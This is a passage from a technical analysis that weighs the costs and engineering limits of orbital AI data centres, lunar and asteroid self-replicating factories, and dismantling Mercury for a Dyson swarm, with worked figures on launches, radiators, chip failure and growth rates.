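| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2B | $22.6B |
| Orbit, median | $100 | $35.0B | $9.4B |
| Orbit, optimistic | $50 | $30.3B | $4.7B |

Orbit reaches parity at a launch cost of around $100 per kilogram, but cheaper launches explain only part of the difference between the orbital cases. Forethought's slower build-out implies about 41,000 tonnes of satellites per gigawatt, at 150 tonnes per launch. For that mass, cutting the launch cost from $250 to $100 per kilogram saves about $6 billion, less than half of the $13 billion gap between the conservative and median cases. Lighter servers and better radiators have to account for much of the rest.

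Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which put orbital computing at about one and a half to more than three times the cost of computing on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject Starmind, but other people built the models. Their estimates may differ from Forethought's more because of assumptions about future launch costs than because of engineering. At a launch cost of roughly $1,500 per kilogram, which Forethought takes as today's cost, its median design would cost about two and a half times as much as a grid-connected data centre. Even at the $1,000 per kilogram that Farrar feared if Starship never achieves full reuse, launch alone would cost $41 billion per gigawatt, more than the entire grid-connected data centre.

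The cost of building on the ground is uncertain too. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, compares only the parts of a ground site that orbit would replace, such as power supplies, cooling and buildings. On the ground these cost $10 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. Spreading that cost over 20 years without interest and adding electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour gives $5 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt for five years. Forethought's median orbital case, at $9.4 billion, is near the middle of that range. Orbit could therefore become cheaper than an expensive ground site long before it became cheaper than an inexpensive one, and Turyshev describes break-even as a region rather than a single threshold.

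Supporters of orbital computing also have arguments that don't depend on cost. Security is a better one than avoiding the wait for a grid connection, which can take up to five years for new data centres in many parts of the United States. Companies on the ground can generate their own power, and xAI, Musk's AI company, opened its Memphis data centre in 122 days partly by using gas turbines. On security, Forethought thinks an AI model would be much harder to steal from orbit, where nobody can walk up to the computer, though anti-satellite weapons would make the computer easier to destroy. *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI at the University of Virginia, predicts that orbit will stay more expensive in the near term but argues that the United States should also consider its military value, since China is building Three-Body into its military and intelligence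 strategy.

### Getting rid of heat

The best-known objection to computing in orbit is cooling. On Earth, fans and water carry heat away from chips, but a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a surface radiates a power of εσT⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates on a scale from 0 to 1. Because power rises with T⁴, a small rise in temperature makes a radiator much more effective.

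Forethought considers a flat panel at 20°C (293 kelvin), coated in white paint with an emissivity of 0.92. Its two sides together radiate

2 × 0.92 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 293⁴ ≈ 770 watts per square metre

Each square metre of radiator also absorbs about 137 watts from the Sun and the Earth, so it gets rid of a net 633 watts. One megawatt of computing needs about 1,600 square metres of radiator, and a gigawatt needs 1.6 square kilometres. At 40°C, each square metre gets rid of a net 866 watts, and the area for a gigawatt falls to about 1.2 square kilometres. The solar panels for the same gigawatt would cover about 8 square kilometres.

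Forethought seems to have slightly underestimated the heat the panel absorbs from Earth, because white paint absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it. Correcting this lowers the 633-watt figure by about 8%. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun would more than offset that reduction.

Weight is the harder problem. The International Space Station's radiators, designed in the 1990s, radiate only about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, a gigawatt would need 77,000 tonnes of radiators, nearly twice the mass of the whole data centre in Forethought's slow build-out. Thin carbon-fibre panels might radiate 175 watts per kilogram at 20°C, or 360 with a lighter design at 40°C, which would cut the mass to between 2,800 and 5,700 tonnes. NASA's ground tests of related materials suggest about 90 watts per kilogram. Nobody has deployed radiators this light at close to the required size.

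Cooling in orbit is physically possible, but cost parity at $100 per kilogram depends on radiators that nobody has flown. If they worked, they would account for only 2 to 4.5% of the total cost. In the most pessimistic estimates Forethought found, radiators make up as much as 60% of a satellite's mass. At $100 per kilogram, that would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt, enough to eliminate the median case's advantage over both the grid and gas-backed solar.

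Engineers could also avoid separate radiators. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar array, between the cells and a sheet that supports them and radiates their heat. The idea makes sense because the array is already several times larger than the radiator needs to be.

### Broken chips and slow links

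On the ground, a technician replaces a failed chip and the rest of the data centre keeps working. In orbit the chip stays dead, along with the share of the panels and radiators that served it. Forethought bases its 9% yearly failure rate on a cluster of 16,384 chips at Meta that suffered 419 hardware failures in 54 days. After five years the surviving share would be

0.91⁵ ≈ 62%

As a compromise, Forethought adds the missing 38% to the cost of launch and everything except the chips. An operator who wanted a full gigawatt still working at the end of the fifth year would have to launch 60% extra, while one who cared only about the average over five years would need about 25%. The failure rate affects the cost more than the choice between these methods. If every failure at Meta had permanently disabled a chip, the rate would be about 17% a year, and fewer than 40% of the chips would still work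 after five years. Space has no dust or humidity, which might help, but it has more radiation.

Forethought mentions, but does not count, a saving from smaller solar arrays. It assumes the panels lose 8% of their output each year, so it makes the arrays about 50% larger than they need to be at first. Because the chips fail at nearly the same rate, the ageing panels could power all the remaining chips without most of that extra area.

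Repair could become possible if satellites were large enough to be worth visiting. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) divides a one-megawatt design into 200 cartridges of 5 kilowatts each, so one failure removes only half a percent of the computing. Robots kept aboard could swap failed cartridges if they were more capable than today's. Repair would therefore be easier for a robot economy than it is for SpaceX.

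Connections between satellites limit what the computers can do. To train a large AI model, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. Today's commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres, which is orders of magnitude too slow. Suncatcher would fly its satellites a kilometre or less apart. At that distance, each pair of laser terminals might carry 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits a second, but the satellites would have to hold formation and aim their lasers very precisely. Starcloud would instead attach modules of about 40 megawatts to a single large structure. A gigawatt would take 25 of them, and nobody has assembled anything like that in space.

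Running a finished model, known as inference, is much easier to spread across satellites than training, because each user's request is separate and the signal takes only a few milliseconds to reach the ground. Early orbital data centres would probably do mostly inference, which is still a large market. Starcloud's single-chip training run doesn't show that a leading AI could be trained in orbit.

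### Radiation and debris

The radiation risk depends heavily on altitude. At 550 kilometres, behind 10 millimetres of aluminium, a chip would receive about 750 rads over five years. Google fired protons at its AI chips and saw the first memory irregularities at 2,000 rads, with no permanent failures up to 15,000. At 800 kilometres the dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year, so memory irregularities could start within a year or two.

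Radiation also flips individual bits in memory. Error-correcting codes catch nearly all of these flips, leaving 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrected errors per chip each year. This rate hardly matters for inference, but 100,000 chips training one model would have 3 to 27 such errors a day. The operator would need to catch them or show that training could tolerate them.

The altitudes in SpaceX's plan make both radiation and debris worse. Four of Starmind's six bands start at 686 kilometres or higher, and Canales reports that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600. Air drag pulls dead satellites down fairly quickly from low orbits, but much more slowly from higher ones. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the FCC accepted the company's debris plan only below 600 kilometres, and SpaceX must submit a final plan for the higher bands before launching. The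 FCC deferred SpaceX's request for the option of moving some old satellites to other orbits round the Earth or into orbit round the Sun. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space safety, had warned that nobody knows how to clean up after failed attempts to send satellites into orbit round the Sun on this scale.

Starlink's safety record covers much less hardware than is planned for orbital computing. In about 27,000 satellite-years, SpaceX has not confirmed any failure caused by a debris strike. Even if every one of those satellites had carried the newest design's 257 square metres of solar panel, their total exposure would be equivalent to about 7 million square metres for a year. One gigawatt of orbital computing, with nearly 10 square kilometres of panels and radiators, would exceed that in nine months. Most hits on a panel would only make a small hole, so the greater exposure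 doesn't imply disaster.

Starlink satellites make over 300,000 manoeuvres a year to avoid collisions, or 35 to 40 each. At the same rate, a million satellites would make 35 to 40 million, and the rate would probably rise as the orbits filled up. A serious collision could start a chain reaction, known as Kessler syndrome, in which fragments destroy more satellites and create more fragments. Forethought doesn't expect this to stop orbital data centres but thinks they would need better traffic control and eventually a way to remove debris.

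Satellites that burn up in the atmosphere also pollute it with aluminium oxide. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital computing would produce 30 to 70 times as much as the large satellite constellations already planned, which could affect the ozone layer. Smith reports that the FCC considers harm to the environment and to astronomy outside its jurisdiction. If the pollution proved dangerous, another authority would have to deal with it, and limits on reentry could restrict the number of satellites.

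### How many launches it would take

In Forethought's slow build-out, Starship becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030. SpaceX has 18 of them the next year, each flying every six days, so together they make

18 × 365 / 6 = 1,095 flights

These flights put the 4 gigawatts mentioned earlier into orbit, at about 270 per gigawatt. By then companies may have built 100 gigawatts of data centres on the ground.

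In the fast build-out, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse by 2027, has at least 48 Starships by early 2028 and makes more than 10,000 flights that year. Up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030. At 270 flights per gigawatt, this would take 27,000 flights, so SpaceX would have to keep up its 2028 pace for nearly three years or make its satellites much lighter. Starship met one condition of the fast build-out when it began carrying Starlink satellites to orbit in 2026, but achieving rapid reuse within the next year would be a remarkable acceleration.

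To reach its goal of launching 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would need about 27,000 flights a year, or 74 a day. Canales counts about 145 flights a year as approved or cleared, which could launch only about half a gigawatt. EconoTimes reports that Musk expects SpaceX to add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on the ground in 2027.

Musk's estimate is more favourable. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes an October 2025 statement in which he supposed that each ton of satellite could supply 100 kilowatts of computing, so a million tons a year would add 100 gigawatts. At 150 tonnes per flight, this would take about 6,700 flights a year, consistent with the "thousands of launches per year" in SpaceX's prospectus. But it allows only 10 kilograms per kilowatt, about a quarter of the mass in Forethought's slow build-out. The lightest solar array that Forethought models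 weighs 8.4 kilograms per kilowatt and its lightest radiator weighs 2.8, which together exceed that limit even without chips. Musk's figure would need lighter panels than Forethought thought feasible, or panels with no spare capacity for ageing.

Satellites also wear out. If SpaceX reached its target of 10,000 flights a year and used every one for data centres, it could add about 37 gigawatts annually. If each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would stop growing at around 185 gigawatts, because every flight would then carry replacements.

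### Whether computing could pay for the rockets

Orbital computing could supply the demand for launches that Starlink can't, but the profit per flight might be small. Forethought's median estimate for an orbital data centre is $1.8 billion per gigawatt lower than its cheapest estimate for one on the ground. If SpaceX kept all of that saving, it would earn about $6.7 million per flight above the cost of launching. To cover the $3 billion it spent on Starship research and development in 2025, it would have to launch nearly 1.7 gigawatts a year on about 450 flights. In the optimistic case, the saving is $6.5 billion per gigawatt, and about 125 flights would be enough.

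Even a modest orbital computing business would leave SpaceX with plenty of rockets for the Moon, since a seed factory needs only about three flights' worth of cargo. But data centres in low orbit wouldn't pay for refuelling in space, lunar landers or mining machines, so someone would need another reason to develop those.

At first, launches are a tighter limit than chips. 145 flights could lift at most half a gigawatt a year, which would use only a small fraction of the world's AI chips. Forethought expects chips to become the bottleneck once Starship flies often enough. If the ground build-out of about 100 gigawatts by 2030 is a fair measure of chip supply, manufacturers might produce enough chips for 20 to 25 gigawatts a year, and sending all of them to orbit would take about 5,400 to 6,800 flights a year. More flights than that wouldn't help without more chips. SpaceX's 100 gigawatts a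 year would require about $2.6 trillion of computing hardware annually.

A chip shortage would also make computing in orbit less attractive. Operators on the ground can repair old computers and run them for as long as they are useful, but computers in low orbit eventually burn up with their satellites. Companies that couldn't buy enough chips would be reluctant to destroy working ones.

A superintelligence might have less reason to put computers in orbit than SpaceX does now, even though it could build more chip plants and lighter satellites. Special economic zones would remove the need for the permits that slow data centres on the ground, and robots could install solar panels cheaply in deserts. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered computing would take 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres of land, at most about a thousandth of the Sahara. An AI that wanted more computing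 would probably build on a lot of desert land before it needed orbit.

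## Engineering studies of mining and manufacture on the Moon and asteroids

Data centres in low orbit would create demand for rocket launches, but people would still build every part on Earth. The scenario endings depend on machines that dig up material on other bodies and turn it into more machines. Engineers have been designing such factories for nearly half a century, in enough detail to estimate their weight, power and growth rate.

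### NASA's self-copying factory

NASA's 1980 summer study was a ten-week workshop at the University of Santa Clara in California. In a press release, NASA (1980) said that the participants, who included 18 professors, were looking 25 years ahead. One of their four subjects was a lunar factory that builds copies of itself.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how a 100-tonne seed landed on the Moon would grow into a factory. Robots from the seed first put up a temporary solar array. Five paving robots then spend a year melting soil into basalt slabs for a platform, while others assemble the factory on the part already finished. One section of the factory extracts useful elements from lunar soil, a second casts and cuts parts, and a third assembles them. The finished factory is 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells, and makes 100 tonnes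 of its own components a year.

The team chose the one-year copying time in advance and then estimated the machinery required to meet it. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes, drawing 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. The design therefore shows roughly what a factory would need to copy itself in a year, but not that engineers could build such a factory.

These are also working years, and the study's growth table allows two calendar years for each, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. The study's claim that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years" therefore means 20 calendar years. It also assumes that all the existing factories work together on each new one, which starts work as soon as it is finished. If each factory built its own copy instead, output after 20 calendar years would be about 51,000 tonnes a year.

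The study's analysis of materials may be its most useful part. For each element in a machine, the team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process. Soil from the Moon's dark plains contains about 7% aluminium but only 14 parts per million of copper. If the factory recovered 93% of each metal, a kilogram of aluminium would take about 16 kilograms of soil, and a kilogram of copper would take 75 tonnes. The design therefore uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt. If the factory used only 18 elements, it could get all its materials from 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. It would need nearly 3,000 kilograms if it used the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s.

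### Starting with crude machines

When Metzger and colleagues wrote, reaching low Earth orbit typically cost about $10,000 per kilogram, and launching a 100-tonne lunar factory would have cost about $4 billion. To cut that cost, they proposed landing a few modern machines that couldn't copy themselves but could build cruder ones. They compared the cruder machines to those of the 1700s. The lunar industry would gradually improve its machines until it caught up with Earth. This could take decades instead of centuries because engineers on Earth already know how to make the better machines and could send electronics in the meantime.

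The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. The excavators deliver 20 kilograms of soil an hour, and the printers make 4 kilograms of parts. At a site near the poles with sunlight 70% of the time, that comes to

4 × 8,766 × 0.7 ≈ 24,500 kilograms a year

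The refinery's first alloys are impure and weak, so the second generation of machines has to be 2.5 times as heavy as the original machines. A crude copy of the whole set would weigh about 19 tonnes, or nine months' output. The third generation is 1.5 times as heavy as the original, and later ones are no heavier.

A spreadsheet models the industry through seven generations of machines, tracking mass, energy and assembly time. It cautiously assumes that most old machines are retired whenever a new generation is ready. In the fast version, the printers run at full capacity, and the industry receives 41 tonnes from Earth in total and grows to 40,000 tonnes, with as many as 100,000 robots. In the slow version, the printers run at half that rate, and the industry stays at around 100 tonnes until it can make all its own parts. It needs only 12 tonnes from Earth, but ends at 156 tonnes with 60 robots.

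The abstract gives a period of about 20 years, but in the main runs the seven sets are two years apart, so the last comes 12 years after the first. Growing from 7.7 tonnes to 40,000 takes just over 12 doublings, which is about one a year over 12 years, or one every 19 months over 20 years. After that, the paper assumes that the industry triples every year, or doubles about every eight months. At that rate it would overtake the United States in energy use within 11 years. But to triple, every set of machines would have to build two more sets each year, which is the most that the model allows.

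The result depends heavily on how fast the printers work. The model assumes that each prints 0.5 kilograms an hour, though commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, the first set would produce only 4.9 tonnes a year, according to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), so a crude copy would take about four years. Landing more printers helps only up to a point, because the next generation needs printers too. Metzger and colleagues calculate that a 300-kilogram printer running 70% of the time at 0.1 kilograms an hour would print its own weight in about three months. The correct figure is nearly six months, and a crude successor would take 15 months. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds instead and casting most of the parts in iron or aluminium, which should be much faster.

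### How quickly factory machines can copy themselves

Mikhail Shubov's *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* argues for a doubling time of less than a year. Shubov looked up how long ordinary factory machines take to produce their own weight. A 25-tonne machine that makes thin steel pipe takes two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. Shubov estimates that the whole process would take 12 to 20 days if a typical piece of metal passes through five machines. The proposal also lists an industrial 3D printer that deposits 3 to 9 kilograms an hour, at least six times the rate in the model above.

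So shaping metal probably wouldn't limit growth to one doubling a year. But these times leave out smelting, power plants and most assembly. They have the same weakness as *AI 2027*'s comparison with Tesla's Shanghai factory, because a pipe machine contains motors, bearings and electronics that it can't make.

People would guide Shubov's factory from Earth if it were on the Moon, and on site if it were anywhere else. Setting up the first colony beyond the Moon would take about ten years, and Shubov thinks the whole programme would probably cost $500 billion or more. After 10 to 12 doublings, a colony would have several million tonnes of machinery and structures, and after another 15 to 18 it would have about a trillion tonnes. These figures imply that the first factory weighs between 1,000 and 5,000 tonnes, far more than those in the other designs. Shubov suspects that a fully automatic factory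 may come only after people have colonised the solar system, whereas in the scenario endings the robots go first.

The table compares these growth rates and shows how long 100 tonnes would take to grow to the trillion tonnes of *AI 2027*'s rings at each rate.

| Design | Doubling time | Time from 100 tonnes to a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Gilbreath, each factory builds its own copy | 24 months | 66 years |
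| Freitas and Gilbreath, factories work together | 17 months | 46 years |
| Metzger and colleagues, slow version over 12 years | 33 months | 92 years |
| Metzger and colleagues, fast version over 12 years | 12 months | 33 years |
| Metzger and colleagues, assumed later growth | 8 months | 21 years |
| Shubov's hoped-for rate | Under 12 months | Under 33 years |

The race ending allows less than five years, so machinery that started at 100 tonnes would have to double about every seven weeks.

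### Closure and why chips come last

All these growth rates assume that the missing parts keep arriving from Earth. Suppose an industry of 40,000 tonnes doubles in a year and makes 95% of its own mass. It adds 40,000 tonnes of machinery, so it has to import

(1 − 0.95) × 40,000 = 2,000 tonnes

The next year it adds 80,000 tonnes and imports 4,000. If each tonne landed requires four tonnes in low Earth orbit, the first year's imports would fill about 53 Starships.

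An industry that made everything except its electronics would produce about 95% of its own mass. In the first set of machines that Metzger and colleagues describe, electronics account for 390 kilograms out of 7.7 tonnes. Their fifth generation makes 99% of its own electronics, which would cut the 2,000 tonnes to 20.

At Forethought's launch price of $93 per kilogram, launching enough mass to land one kilogram on the Moon costs about $370. That is hundreds of times the price of a kilogram of ordinary steel but a small fraction of the price of a kilogram of advanced chips, so it makes sense to produce steel on the Moon before chips.

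Chips are also among the hardest parts to make. In the same model, the third generation builds 80 tonnes of construction equipment, which the fourth uses to build dust-free laboratories. In the fifth generation, machines in these laboratories, run by chips from Earth, print the first lunar circuits. The lunar chips have fewer transistors than those made on Earth, so engineers would have to design the lunar machines to work with them.

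Freitas and Gilbreath call the imports "vitamin parts" and include ball bearings and precision instruments among them. A bearing is only a few pieces of steel, but making one takes a very accurate grinder and instruments to check its work, which need precise parts of their own. The list of missing parts eventually ends if each one leads, on average, to less than one more, and otherwise it never ends. The 1980 team was confident that the list would end, because industry on Earth makes all of its own machines, but admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient industry could be.

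A high closure percentage also doesn't guarantee that an industry can keep running. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* points out that a surplus of steel can't make up for a shortage of motors, electronics or measuring equipment. A factory with 99% closure would still stop if the missing 1% included the only part that could repair its excavators.

Solar cells may also have to be imported. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the first set of machines makes them on the Moon, but Shubov thinks depositing such thin semiconductor layers may be too complicated for a lunar base. Shubov would instead send bare cells from Earth and cover them with lunar glass. The cells can be light enough that one tonne would supply 1.7 megawatts, the nominal power of the 1980 factory, so importing them would reduce closure by only about one percentage point.

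### What people have done so far

Nobody has yet produced metal in space from lunar or asteroid material. The excavators in the 7.7-tonne set would dig up as much in a day as astronauts and robotic probes have ever brought back from the Moon. That total is less than 400 kilograms of rock and soil, nearly all of it from six Apollo missions.

The closest thing to a working chemical plant on another world was MOXIE, an experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover. Between 2021 and 2023 it made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere, at up to 12 grams an hour. The lunar plant would have to make 1.8 kilograms of gases an hour, 150 times MOXIE's peak rate, and would start with soil or ice instead of air. NASA and its partners tested machines for extracting oxygen from soil on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010. *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026) describes how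 researchers have also made building materials from imitation lunar soil by heating it, microwaving it or using it in 3D printers. These materials would be useful for landing pads and walls, but a factory would need to make more than building materials to grow.

Getting equipment to the surface in working order is also difficult. Five private landers tried to touch down on the Moon between 2023 and mid-2025, and only Firefly's Blue Ghost stayed upright and completed its mission. Another lander, which carried a NASA drill to look for ice near the south pole, ended up on its side in a crater.

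Asteroid missions have brought back much less. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned about 5 grams in 2020 after a six-year trip, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned about 120 grams in 2023 after seven years. Two mining start-ups, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, ran into financial trouble and had new owners by early 2019. Neither had sent a spacecraft to an asteroid by then. A third, AstroForge, launched a small probe towards one in February 2025 and soon lost contact with it.

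This record is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do, because the missions were few and mostly scientific. But it means designers have to guess how quickly lunar machines would wear out and how pure their metals would be.

### SpaceX's plans

SpaceX wants to avoid part of the closure problem by sending chips from Earth to the satellite factories Musk plans to build on the Moon. The prospectus for its June 2026 share sale describes this plan, which also includes a mass driver, according to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026). City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes the company's belief that a presence on the Moon will "enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth".

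SpaceX has announced no firm date for its robotic factories on the Moon. Musk told investors on 4 August 2026 that they would come "faster than you think" (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). But in the risk section of its prospectus, SpaceX warns that its lunar plans are at an early stage and may never make money (quoted via Reuters in Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*).

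*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarises the long-term plan, in which SpaceX would launch about a gigawatt of computing a year by the end of 2027 and a terawatt a year within several more years. Eventually, lunar factories would make solar panels and radiators, and the mass driver would launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year. At Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, 500 terawatts would weigh 5 billion tonnes. The 1980 study's most optimistic growth table reaches nearly 4 billion tonnes a year, but only after 36 calendar years. At Forethought's prices, the computing hardware would cost about $13 quadrillion, or roughly a century of the world's economic output. Chips would therefore have to become much cheaper before lunar factories could be useful on that scale.

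Cheap launches from Earth would also weaken the case for building satellites on the Moon. Propellant is a small part of Starship's launch cost, although Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science quoted by Kovac, says the Moon makes sense because fuel is the most expensive part of a launch. If Starship reaches $93 per kilogram, a lunar factory could save at most that much on each kilogram of satellite sent to low Earth orbit, so it would have to make the satellite almost as cheaply as a factory on Earth. Building on the Moon makes more sense for material that would stay there or go further out, and for quantities too large to launch from Earth.

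NASA's Moon base could provide some of the necessary infrastructure. On 7 November 2026 the agency chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion of lunar deliveries over the next decade. Osmonbekov reports that NASA plans to set up power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032, and then make the base suitable for longer stays. In the race ending, robots begin spreading through the solar system midway through that construction period.

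### What AI would change

AI would change the assumptions about how the machines are controlled more than any others. Metzger and colleagues expected people on Earth to operate the first lunar robots despite a round-trip signal delay of 2.5 seconds. Each operator would work in a simulation of the site, and the robot would copy the operator's movements. Their plan required robots about as intelligent as mice by the end of the process, and they expected such robots to exist by 2030. A superintelligence could run the factory from the start, without the large and growing workforce that remote control requires.

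Better robots would save less time than one might expect because the printers would still make parts at the same rate. They would, however, reduce the mass the industry needs from Earth. That mass would fall from about 41 tonnes to about 12 if robots assembled each machine three times as fast, and rise to about 83 if they took three times as long.

AI would also take over most of the design work. Shubov estimates that the equipment for shaping and assembling metal might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years to develop. A million AIs working at the speed of human experts could do 300,000 expert-years of work in less than four months, not counting time for experiments. They could also redesign machines to use common elements and fewer imported parts, as the 1980 team did with its aluminium wire.

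Metzger and colleagues started small mainly to save on launch costs, so an AI with cheap launches could skip the crude machines. A robot economy with 10,000 Starship flights a year could land 375,000 tonnes of modern equipment in the first year, equivalent to almost 12 doublings of a 100-tonne seed. Reaching a trillion tonnes would take about 21 more doublings. To finish within five years, the machines would have to double in a little under three months, still much faster than in any of the lunar designs.

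*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that what limits machine industry in space is robotics, reliable manufacturing and precision supply chains, with no obvious shortage of materials. AI could help with all three, but power would remain a problem on most of the Moon. Away from the poles, solar panels would work only about 40% of the time, compared with 70% at the best polar sites. Each generation would produce 43% less, and the losses would compound. After six generations the industry would be only

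(0.4 / 0.7)⁶ ≈ 3.5%

as large. This simple calculation agrees with the spreadsheet, in which the difference in sunlight reduces growth by more than a factor of ten.

Batteries wouldn't help much. Running a 1.7-megawatt factory through a two-week night would take about 600 megawatt-hours of storage. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the batteries would weigh 3,000 tonnes, 30 times as much as the factory. Nuclear reactors are more promising. Shubov cites designs for space reactors that weigh less than 30 kilograms per kilowatt, so one for this factory would weigh at most about 50 tonnes. None of these large reactors has flown. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* proposes eventually building reactors from lunar resources, which would add uranium mining and fuel production to the factory's other tasks.

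Lunar dust would also wear out machinery faster than dust on Earth. The grains are sharp because no wind or water has smoothed them, and they cling to surfaces by static electricity. Digging stirs up more dust. An AI could design better seals, but testing them would still take time.

Building each generation differently makes testing harder. If a self-copying factory works, its copies probably will too. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, each generation uses new alloys and most also use new equipment, so every two years the robots would start up machines that had never run on the Moon. This is another reason for an AI to send modern equipment that it has already tested on Earth.

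Asteroids have far more water, carbon and metals than the Moon's polar ice deposits, and Metzger and colleagues want to move the industry there as soon as it can support itself. Their first fleet would carry 72 tonnes of equipment to the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, using 1,400 tonnes of propellant from the Moon. Ceres, the largest body in the belt, gets about an eighth as much sunlight as the Moon, so solar panels there would have to be about eight times as large. The most fuel-efficient trip to Ceres takes about 15 months, and the launch window opens only about that often. If a factory there needed a part from Earth just after a window had closed, it might wait two and a half years.

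## Taking planets apart to build a Dyson swarm

Factories on the Moon and asteroids could supply a large industry near Earth, but a full Dyson swarm needs so much material that most proposals take it from a planet. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with material from its planets and live on the star's energy. He soon explained that the solid shell many people pictured was mechanically impossible and that the collectors would have to be separate objects in orbit (Smith, 2021, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*).

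### The mining loop

The best-known estimate of how long a swarm would take to build comes from *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013). They wanted to know whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, and calculated that the launches would use about as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours. Collecting that energy requires a Dyson swarm, so they estimated how quickly machines could build one from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal.

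The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mines and mass drivers, which throw material into space. There it becomes large mirrors that focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells. These collectors beam power back to Mercury, which the machines use to lift more material.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight collectors catch becomes useful power on Mercury. They assume that a tenth of that power lifts material, while the rest refines it or is lost. Escaping Mercury's gravity takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. They also assume that half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, and that each batch takes five years to be mined, made into working collectors and placed in the right orbit. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre,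 the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

Sunlight at that distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so each square metre of collector can lift

9,000 × 1/3 × 1/10 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.000033 kilograms a second

or about 1,050 kilograms a year. Half of that makes 135 square metres of new collector. A collector therefore repays the energy needed to make and lift it in under three days, and nearly all the time goes on the five-year wait. Power grows in five-year steps at first, which gradually blur into smooth exponential growth. The machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

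Going from one square kilometre to a full sphere takes about 55 doublings, so the swarm doubles every seven months on average, not every five years. If it doubled every five years, the sphere would take about 275 years to build.

Armstrong and Sandberg account for the loop's energy but not its machinery. They assume that the mines, factories and mass drivers exist and that their number keeps up with the power supply. The first square kilometre of panels would supply 3 gigawatts, enough to lift a million tonnes in the first year. Making collectors from half of that material would take 5,000 factories like NASA's 1980 lunar design, each producing 100 tonnes a year.

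They defend this as exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task, including building factories, and they expect self-copying machines and AI at some point in "the next few millennia". The 31 years therefore start whenever such machines exist. In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong called taking planets apart the conservative assumption, because the daring one would be to rely on super-materials that made it unnecessary. Epoch AI considers the paper a striking example of exploratory engineering.

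### How much depends on the delay

A superintelligence might cut the five-year delay. The formula used earlier for construction delays on Earth shows how much this would help. If T is the delay in years, the swarm's growth rate g settles at the solution of

g = 135 × e^(−gT)

The table gives the results of a simplified model, with each run starting from one square kilometre of panels. Like the paper, the model ignores heat and assumes that there is always enough machinery. With a five-year delay, dismantling Mercury takes 36 years, compared with 31 in the paper, but the model is good enough for comparing delays.

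| Delay from ground to working collector | Doubling time once growth settles | Time to put a trillion tonnes of collectors in place | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 39 years | 63 years |
| 5 years | 8 months | 22 years | 36 years |
| 2 years | 4 months | 10 years | 17 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 6 years | 10 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 3.4 years | 6 years |
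| 3 months | 3.5 weeks | 2 years | 3.6 years |

The delay matters far more than the other assumptions. If collectors delivered only a tenth of the power that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, dismantling Mercury would take about 23 years longer, or 59 years instead of 36. Doubling the delay would add 27 years.

The five-year delay is also the number with the least evidence behind it. Armstrong and Sandberg chose it because it is much longer than the 88 days Mercury takes to orbit the Sun, so the collectors would have plenty of time to reach their orbits. They did not estimate how long it takes to refine the metal or build the factories.

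### A trillion tonnes compared with a full swarm

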